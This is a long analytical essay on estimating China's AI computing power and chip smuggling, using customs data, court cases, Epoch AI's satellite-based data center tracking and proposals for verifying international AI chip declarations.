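Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on the CNAS model. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Comparing mirror reports of an arms transfer works the same way.

Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference well. Exporters in Malaysia who break American law have a reason to hide a shipment's destination or contents, but importers in China, where the trade is legal, have less reason to lie. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, or 27 per cent of Epoch AI's median. This number can't simply be added to the median, because the same chips may already be among the alleged cases. Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia.

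Other explanations are possible. Import statistics usually list the country where the goods were made, while export statistics list the next destination. If a factory in Malaysia sold a server to a dealer in Singapore who resold it to China, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. Such a sale could have been legal if the server held H20s or no AI chips. Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free trade zone may also be missing from Malaysia's export figures. The two customs services may also classify the same equipment differently, one as servers and the other as computer parts.

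Exporters in Malaysia also had less reason to hide shipments at first. *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (The Diplomat, June 2025) noted that Malaysia did not treat Nvidia servers as controlled goods, so for most of the period an exporter could have declared them truthfully without breaking Malaysian law, although a truthful record might have helped American investigators.

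Malaysia introduced a permit requirement later in 2025, and its customs officers have since caught false declarations. In October 2026, at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, they seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million that the shippers had declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The shippers wanted to send them on to another Asian country, which officials did not name. The authorities link the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which 72 servers were seized.

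These cases show that smugglers use the method, but not that it explains the gap in 2024–25. To test that, researchers would need records of individual shipments to match each Chinese import with a Malaysian export or show that there was none. Epoch AI claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling.

### The court cases and Nvidia's response

The Supermicro case has produced one conviction. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Prosecutors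 have not charged Supermicro itself. The company said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior managers had not known of the scheme.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to deny that the scheme existed. But it doesn't show how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, and Epoch AI's estimate depends on that number.

The case also shows how an inspection can fail. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers before a Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them. An inspector who compared the stickers with a sales list would have found that they matched. Nvidia's count of 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites could in principle be too high for the same reason.

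No court has ruled on Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Listing a company requires only a judgement that it poses a risk, so the listing is not a finding that the 50,000 chips went to China.

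Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO After Affair Raises Security Concerns*, which summarises an Associated Press report. If the firm publishes its count with serial numbers and locations that others can check, that could remove one of the largest uncertainties in Epoch AI's model.

Nvidia has been more sceptical of the smuggling claims than any of the three research groups. In 2025 it maintained that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* contrasted that claim with the black market in China, and the claim is hard to defend after Sun's plea. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. Nvidia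 also has a stake in the outcome because it sells the chips and used to supply Megaspeed.

The best physical evidence so far is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data center. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server assembler, confirmed that it had delivered the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers and said it had held the necessary export permits and had signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations. Like a single weapon from a war zone, the rack can't show how many others took the same route.

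## Tracking data centers with satellite images and permits

Smugglers can move AI chips in unmarked boxes, but running tens of thousands of them takes a building with a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, most of it usually outdoors. Epoch AI uses that equipment to estimate the computing power of individual sites. In November 2025 it launched the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a database of large AI data centers with a dated record of each site's construction, power and chips. It is the closest equivalent in AI to SIPRI's transfer register, although it records computing capacity rather than deliveries. The data is free to download and reuse, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025).

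### From a building to a number of chips

An entry can cover one building, or several that share an operator or hardware owner and are usually less than 10 km apart. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers estimate the number of chips inside.

They find most sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. For example, they learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While searching for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

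A data center can look like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. In China, it is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible.

The researchers then date the construction using free, frequent images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. These images are detailed enough to show when builders cleared the land or finished a roof, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. Epoch AI also uses drone videos and thermal images for some sites.

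Permits can reveal what a company plans to build. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, so the total capacity is a rough guide to the site's power, though this is becoming less true of the largest AI data centers. Applications often also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. But companies change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

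Cooling equipment gives a better idea of what a company has actually built. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the equipment must be able to remove about as much heat as the site uses power. Epoch AI's researchers took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and estimated how cooling capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. They then calculate:

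**IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

**Facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness**

IT power is the power the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes this ratio is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

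One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW using standard conversions. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so at Google's default ratio of facility power to IT power, the building's IT power should be between about 175 and 210 MW.

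The last step converts power into chips:

**Number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)**

For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power draw by 1.74 to account for overhead. A chip that draws 1,000 watts therefore needs 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 MW of IT power can supply about 57,000 such chips. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100 gives the site's computing power in H100e.

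This step depends on knowing the type of chip, which companies seldom disclose. Epoch AI usually infers it from its estimates of which chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. For example, it assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft data center that was running by the second quarter of 2025. The chip type can affect the estimate more than the site's power does. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100e, spread over four types of TPU. Epoch AI expects 395 MW and 904,000 H100e in 2028. IT power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled, presumably because newer TPUs do much more work per watt.

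### How accurate the power estimates are

According to product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model estimates, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases it compared them with another reference, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and they were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value.

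That range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the errors were larger at first and the researchers then tuned the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a true value between about 71 and 140 MW.

Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six sources for the power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports of its capacity and calculations from the cooling equipment and the chips. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure, but the highest estimate is 29 per cent above that.

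The researchers can also misidentify equipment. They mistook air-cooled condensers at the Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that inflated an estimate by 30 per cent might go unnoticed.

Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them, so its researchers need permits or company statements to estimate the buildings' power. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

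Forecasts of future capacity are less reliable than estimates of what already exists. At the launch, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. By November, according to Epoch AI, Prometheus was not among the five largest sites in the hub, the smallest of which had 473 MW of IT power. Facility power is at most about 50 per cent higher than IT power, so Prometheus probably still had less than about 710 MW of facility power.

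### How much of the world's capacity the hub covers

The hub began with 13 large sites, all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15 per cent of the 15 million that chip companies had delivered worldwide. This 15 per cent was the share that the hub covered, though TechSpot later described it as the hidden part of the world's computing power.

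The hub now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Fourteen of the sites are in Texas, and DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor, Malaysia, is the fifth largest. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of these capacity figures because of maintenance and idle time.

Epoch AI estimates that the hub covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power on 6 November 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The world total comes from Epoch AI's count of chip sales, so an error in that count would change the estimate.

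Some capacity is missing by design, because the hub mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest ones. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make the coverage more balanced. But 45 per cent is a worldwide average, and the share for any one country could be very different.

### The earlier count from public announcements

Before the hub existed, researchers relied mainly on what owners chose to publish. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found through automated web searches, existing lists and company announcements. It includes a system if its chips were on one campus and it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

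They estimated that they had captured 10 to 20 per cent of all such capacity. They arrived at this range by comparing their data with four kinds of public figures. One comparison was with the number of chips produced:

| Chip | In the dataset | Public estimate of production | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 2.5–4.5 million | 18–33 per cent |
| Nvidia A100 | 234,000 | 1.5–3 million | 8–16 per cent |
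| AMD MI300 | 72,000 | 400,000 | 18 per cent |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | Over 4 million | Under 4 per cent |
| Nvidia H800 and A800, for China | 2,000 | Over 200,000 | About 1 per cent or less |
| Nvidia H20, for China | None | 1 million | None |
| All chips, including others | 1.2 million | 9.6–13.1 million | 9–12.5 per cent |

The shares for the H100 and H200 follow from the numbers in the row. The paper gives 20 to 37 per cent, which doesn't quite match its totals, but the difference hardly affects the result.

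Pilz and colleagues also compared their dataset with reports of how many chips eight large companies owned. It covered about 15 per cent of those chips overall, but the share varied by company: 43 per cent of Meta's, 14 to 25 per cent of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. For China, they compared their total with an estimate by IDC, a market research firm, and found that the dataset covered between 10 and 20 per cent of the country's computing power in each year from 2020 to 2024.

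The fourth comparison gave a much higher figure, with the dataset containing a plausible system for about half of the 25 largest known training runs. This is probably because companies publicise their biggest systems and have little reason to announce the rest. Announcements therefore seem to be a fair guide to the leading sites but a poor guide to a country's total.

All these percentages depend on press reports and analysts' estimates of the true totals, which Pilz and colleagues could not verify. Some of the chips in the totals may also have been in transit or in systems too small to count. The 10 to 20 per cent range is therefore a judgement based on several rough comparisons, not a statistical interval.

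A small sample can still show how computing power is distributed. Pilz and colleagues put the American share at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, not far from the 72 and 10 per cent in Epoch AI's later import data. But their dataset could not be used to verify an individual owner's claims, because the owner's announcement was often the only source. For most systems, they also recorded the date of the first report, which they expected to be weeks or months after the system began operating. Satellite images can provide a better check on owners' claims and more accurate start dates.

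### Horinger, where permits are not public

Most sites in the hub are in the United States, where local governments publish permits. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a better test of how well the method works in a less open country. Epoch AI published a study of the site in November 2026. The hub's entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, draws on satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and chip data, but not on permits.

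| Date | What happened on the site | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing began | None | None |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 in operation | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, crane over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 in operation | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 in operation | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
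| December 2026, forecast | Building 2 opens | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028, forecast | Building 6 opens | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

The researchers judged whether a building was in operation mainly by looking for spinning fans. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the image and a still one doesn't. The researchers also saw cars parked in front of Building 4.

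This evidence shows only that a building had started operating by a certain date. Building 1 was structurally complete by 24 February 2025 and its fans were turning on 11 June, so it could have started at any time in between. Forecasts are even less precise. Epoch AI estimated that Building 2 would open three months after a completion filing that the local government had announced in September.

The study's estimate of the site's power agreed fairly well with other evidence in the images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the four buildings with dense cooling have a capacity of 286 MW, including one that had not yet opened. Epoch AI compared this with its estimates for the substation, 304 MW, and the backup generators, 230 MW, both within about 20 per cent of 286 MW. The comparison is inexact because a substation also supplies the cooling and backup generators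 may not cover the whole site, but it makes a large error in the power estimate less likely.

The number of chips is less certain. Xataka reports an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of an H100's speed, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI inferred this mix from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its data on chip owners assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, so the sales figures don't identify the chips that went to Horinger. Huawei probably uses its own chips on its own campus, but the split between models is an educated guess.

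Epoch AI also assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, are occupied. This is the reported rate for the whole Horinger development zone, not for Huawei's buildings. If Huawei had filled every rack, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000, and about 53,000 if it had filled half. The estimate uses this rate and the filing for Building 2 as well as images, although Xataka writes that Epoch AI used no official data.

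Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and 18 per cent of its IT power (170 MW compared with 946 MW). Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from Huawei's chips, which do only about 40 per cent as much work per megawatt. Horinger is not the largest Chinese site in the hub. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100e, and says only that ByteDance possibly owns and uses the chips.

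Local officials publish a figure that seems to contradict the estimate for Horinger. According to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), official documents put the AI computing power of the whole development zone, which has 62 data center projects at various stages, at about 146,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). Epoch AI estimates 160,000 petaflops for Huawei's site alone.

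However, Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, and the official figure may count 16-bit ones, which most AI chips carry out at half the speed. In 16-bit operations, Huawei's site would have about 80,000 petaflops, a little over half of the zone's total, and the two figures would be compatible. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese sources often don't say which kind of operation they count, and sometimes report only the total for a zone with several campuses. Until officials publish the kind of operation and a figure for each campus, their total can't be used to check Epoch AI's estimate.

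Epoch AI could therefore date Horinger's construction and estimate its power without permits. But nobody has published a reliable count of Huawei's chips there, so the estimate of the site's computing power hasn't been checked the way Nvidia's disclosure allowed for chip sales.

### Checking company claims against images

Satellite images have also exposed false or premature claims by companies. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, describes two cases. The federation is an American research organisation that has long analysed satellite images of nuclear sites. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's hub, so the report isn't an independent review of the hub's method.

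In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman that would open by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Builders were still putting up the steel in August. By then Khazna had postponed the end of the first phase to December 2026. According to the federation's analysis, the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

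The other case is Colossus, the older Memphis site of xAI (now SpaceXAI). According to the federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs had shown 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This check worked because the permit specified how many turbines were allowed, and turbines are large outdoor objects that anyone with a good photograph can count.

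Epoch AI's estimates of the same site's power based on its cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

The federation concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes outside. Images can't show servers, racks or indoor chillers. Clouds can block the view, and a substation next to a data center may serve something else. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Sites are also hard to find unless the analyst knows roughly where to look.

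Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of the researchers behind the earlier dataset, argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they show little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The federation's author accepts that images can't show chips, but argues that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support both positions, because its power estimates are fairly good but its chip counts depend heavily on other data.

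SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose figures Epoch AI used for Huawei's chips, also has a data center model that draws on satellite images. It sells the model to companies, so the public can't inspect it or easily use it to check the hub. Its staff also visit sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, they toured the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia in September 2026 and saw the power system inside one 5 MW hall, which satellites can't show. The campus cools its servers without a conventional central chiller plant, so estimates from a model based on older designs could be wrong.

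### Sites and chips that the method can miss

Small sites are the easiest to miss. Epoch AI says that it misses many data centers below 100 MW, and that together they could have a lot of computing power. Some are in offices or industrial buildings that look ordinary from above. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 50 MW of IT power supports nearly 59,000 H100 equivalents, so about eleven sites of that size could hold all 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

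Even a large site can be hard to find if nobody says where it is. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had started up a 1 GW data center built entirely on Chinese chips, but its source did not give the location.

Shared buildings are difficult to track because cooling equipment shows how much heat a building can give off, but not whose servers produce it. One hall may serve several tenants, and AI companies' agreements to rent part of a cloud company's site are often secret. Ordinary servers may also share the building with AI chips. At Horinger, the researchers could separate the two only by zone, because the North Zone lacked the dense cooling that AI chips need.

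A building may also be partly empty. Tom's Hardware notes that China can put up a 1 GW building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Spinning fans show that something is running inside, but not that every rack is full. A quiet building could still be full of chips, since Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centers used less than 30 per cent of their GPU capacity on average, according to ABC Color.

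Thermal images may help identify empty halls. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the federation suggests using such images to study data centers in operation. They could show that a hall expected to be warm is cold, but it might contain chips that are switched off.

Thermal images wouldn't identify the chips either, because a hall of Huawei chips gives off the same heat as a hall of smuggled Nvidia chips that draws the same power. Horinger's cooling towers would look the same if its 170 MW supplied chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, but the site would have about 200,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

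## Whether independent trackers could test a state's chip declaration

No treaty yet requires a state to declare its AI chips. If a future agreement did, independent trackers could check the declarations, as SIPRI does for the UN Register. How well this would work depends on seven features of the goods and the state declaring them.

### Chips and arms compared

| Feature | Major arms | AI chips | Easier to check |
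|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | 66 supplier states in 2021–25 | Fewer than 20 factories | Chips |
| Visibility | People photograph aircraft and ships, but rarely missiles in crates | Chips sit indoors, and only large sites show from above | Arms |
| Company disclosure | Contracts, often with the number of weapons | Revenue every quarter, seldom the number of chips | Arms for single deals, chips for totals |
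| Resale | A combat aircraft seldom changes owner unnoticed | Dealers sell chips by the hundred | Arms |
| Speed of replacement | Weapons can last for decades | About half of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year | Arms |
| Use from abroad | Rare | Common | Arms |
| Openness of the state | Poor records for secretive states | Poor records for secretive states | Neither |

The figure for factories comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which examines how the United States and China could check each other's AI programmes. With so few producers, a state can't easily buy the most advanced chips from a supplier unknown to trackers. However, it also means the evidence comes from a few companies' accounts. One wrong assumption about the price of a Blackwell chip can distort the estimates for many countries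 at once, whereas an error in SIPRI's record of one arms deal affects only two.

Because chips are replaced quickly, a declaration of them goes out of date sooner than one of conventional arms. A 2017 photograph of a tank is still reasonable evidence that its owner has tanks, but an accurate count of chips from 2023 is a poor guide to the stock today. Newer chips also make sites easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a hidden site that needs 6 MW today could be replaced in three years by one that does the same work on about 1.5 MW.

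Remote use of chips has no close parallel in the arms trade. Fortune (2025) describes a case, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Like the lease to Tencent that Oracle cancelled, such use would not appear in a declaration of chips on Chinese territory.

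A secretive government can also stop publishing the records that trackers use. C4ADS found restricted chips at Chinese universities by reading government records that Beijing could withhold in the future. When Russia stopped reporting its arms exports, SIPRI could still look for photographs of Russian aircraft in other countries, but outsiders can't photograph the chips inside a data center.

### A worked example: China at the end of 2025

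China has made no declaration of this kind, so the following example is only an illustration. Epoch AI estimates that the known smuggling allegations cover almost 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or produced itself. That implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100e.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the legal and domestic stock was exactly 1.2 million, the total was between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.86 million. Suppose China had declared one of these totals:

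| Declared total (H100e) | Position relative to the interval | Difference from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | Below it | 660,000 too low |
| 1.5 million | Just inside it | 360,000 too low |
| 1.9 million | Near the middle | Negligible |
| 3 million | Above it | 1.1 million too high |

A declaration of 1.2 million would imply that no smuggled chips had reached China. Sun's guilty plea and the Blackwell rack in Shanghai make that very hard to believe. But officials could still have made the declaration honestly if they counted only the chips they knew about. A higher declaration could also be false, for example if a government exaggerated its computing power to impress rivals or investors.

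Trackers who objected only to figures outside the interval could not contradict a declaration of 1.5 million. This test is lenient, because Epoch AI's model gives only about a one in twenty chance that the true total is that low. A government could correctly reply that these odds depend on a guess about the detection rate.

An omission of 360,000 H100e would matter a great deal under some proposed agreements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 100,000 H100e could reach that limit in 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). At the same rate, 360,000 would take about 46 minutes, and a single site with 5,000 a little over two days. These times assume that the chips can all work on one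 task, which smuggled chips scattered among many owners couldn't easily do.

### How firm the 1.2 million is

The example treats the legal and domestic stock as known, but it is also an estimate. ChinaTalk's count from April 2026 shows how much the uncertainty varies between sources of computing power:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
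| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3 |

ChinaTalk's legal and domestic total of about 1.36 million includes about 200,000 H100e from Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese designers besides Huawei. Epoch AI's data on chip owners doesn't include these chips, which may explain much of the difference.

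If the errors are independent, combining ChinaTalk's intervals for legal imports and Chinese production with Epoch AI's for smuggling gives a total of roughly 1.5 to 3.0 million. (This adds the three medians and combines the distances from the medians to the ends of their intervals as the square root of the sum of their squares.) This is close to the range in the example, so using the fixed figure of 1.2 million makes little difference. If all three estimates were too high, the total could be as low as 1.25 million, and a declaration of 1.2 million would be only slightly too low.

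The table also suggests that a treaty should ask states to declare their chips by model and origin. A single total combines numbers that trackers know well with numbers they hardly know at all, and a breakdown would let them check the well-known ones separately. ChinaTalk estimates, for example, that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count for only 224,000 H100e because the chip is slow. If China declared 500,000 H20s, its total would fall by only about 150,000 H100e, well within the uncertainty, but the H20 figure would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. UN experts have recommended adding model names to the UN Register, where they would help in the same way.

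### China's own totals

Chinese officials do publish national totals for AI computing power, but the unit makes them hard to use. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025), an article for the consultancy Sinolytics, cites a total of 788 exaflops in 16-bit operations for June 2025, released at a Chinese industry conference. An H100 can carry out about one petaflop, or a thousandth of an exaflop, in 16-bit operations, so the total is nearly 800,000 H100e.

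A reader who commented on ChinaTalk's count quoted a Chinese government speech that put the total at 1,590,000 petaflops by the end of 2025. The comment does not say which kind of operation this refers to:

- If it refers to 16-bit operations, China had about 1.6 million H100e, which falls inside the interval in the example.
- If it refers to 8-bit operations, China had about 800,000, well below even the legal and domestic stock.

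The 16-bit reading is more likely, since the June figure used that unit. If so, the official total would have doubled in six months, and the market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. China may have added chips much faster than IDC expected, or officials may have started counting data centers they had previously left out. Trackers can't tell which explanation is right without a list of what each total includes.

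A declared total of 1.6 million would not show that China had included its smuggled chips, because the total could equally come from a larger legal and domestic stock than Epoch AI estimates.

### Declarations of individual sites

Trackers could test a list of data centers much better than a national chip total. If a state declared every site above a certain size, a satellite image of one large AI data center missing from the list would contradict the declaration, much as the tanks photographed in Belarus contradicted two reports to the UN Register. Trackers would only need to show that the site existed and was above the size limit, without estimating how many chips it held.

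If China omitted Huawei's campus at Horinger from such a list, Epoch AI's dated images and its estimate of 170 MW would be strong evidence that the list was incomplete. But the campus has only about 81,000 H100e, less than 7 per cent of the 1.2 million in the example. A state could accurately declare all its visible sites and still hide a great deal of computing power in small ones.

How small a hidden site could usefully be is the main disagreement in the literature on verifying AI agreements.

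### Hidden sites or chips from the factory

Epoch AI argues that large AI data centers in the United States can be found because it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that cool the equipment. Horinger shows that the method can also work in China. But nobody has a complete list of sites, so the number that researchers have missed is unknown.

Scher and Thiergart think it's better to follow the chips than to search for undeclared data centers. They give three arguments:

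1. **A state could hide sites that matter.** A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW, so a secret site of that size wouldn't stand out. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 H100s, and Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to train one model across many sites. Even if that cost 30 per cent more, a state could afford it.
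2. **Most data centers have nothing to do with AI.** They cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data center power went to other uses. Inspectors would have to visit hundreds of irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks.
3. **The supply chain is narrow.** It is easier to watch fewer than 20 factories than to search a whole country for buildings.

The 360,000 H100e missing from a declaration of 1.5 million would fit into 72 sites of 5,000 H100s each. All of them would be far smaller than 100 MW, the size below which Epoch AI says it begins to miss many data centers.

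The first argument depends on how well training works across distant sites. If developers need most of their chips in one place, a violator must build something large, and Epoch AI's argument is nearly enough. Scher and Thiergart based their expectation on published research, mostly at small scale, and on Google's statement that it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. But Google's sites had fast connections and no need for secrecy, so the evidence that hidden sites could do the same is weaker. Many other uses of AI, such as running copies of a finished model, are easier to split among small sites.

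Tracking chips from the factory onward misses those already sold, which totaled about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Scher and Thiergart propose that states first find the existing chips, through their own reports and physical inspections, and then track new ones.

Fast growth in sales would help such a system catch up. If it had started at the beginning of 2026 and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, after one year it would cover more than half of all computing power ever sold, and after two years about four-fifths. These figures are extrapolations and assume that the system includes factories in China.

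Scher and Thiergart's preferred method, recording serial numbers as chips leave the production line, is mainly for governments because independent trackers have no access to factories. They also recommend monitoring data center construction, which outsiders can do.

### Open sources as a guide for inspectors

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared chips are used as their owners claim and checking that nobody has undeclared ones. Of the six main methods they describe, three use technical devices in or around the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

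Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either too narrow to complete one of these tasks or clearly possible to evade. A state could put a data center underground or disguise it as another kind of building. Inspectors can still use the images to find sites to visit, and can determine what is inside by inspecting them.

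A state that tries to hide a data center from satellites may expose itself in other ways. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data center built underwater. No satellite would find it, but few companies have experience with underwater construction, and one of their employees might report the project.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives open sources a larger role. It would require states to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100e and would use several methods to look for undeclared ones. The table shows how useful the authors expect some of these methods to be for checking a foreign state, by size of cluster:

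| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | No | No |
| Monitoring of power use | Very | Very | No | No | No |
| Monitoring of the black market | No | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales records along the supply chain | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |

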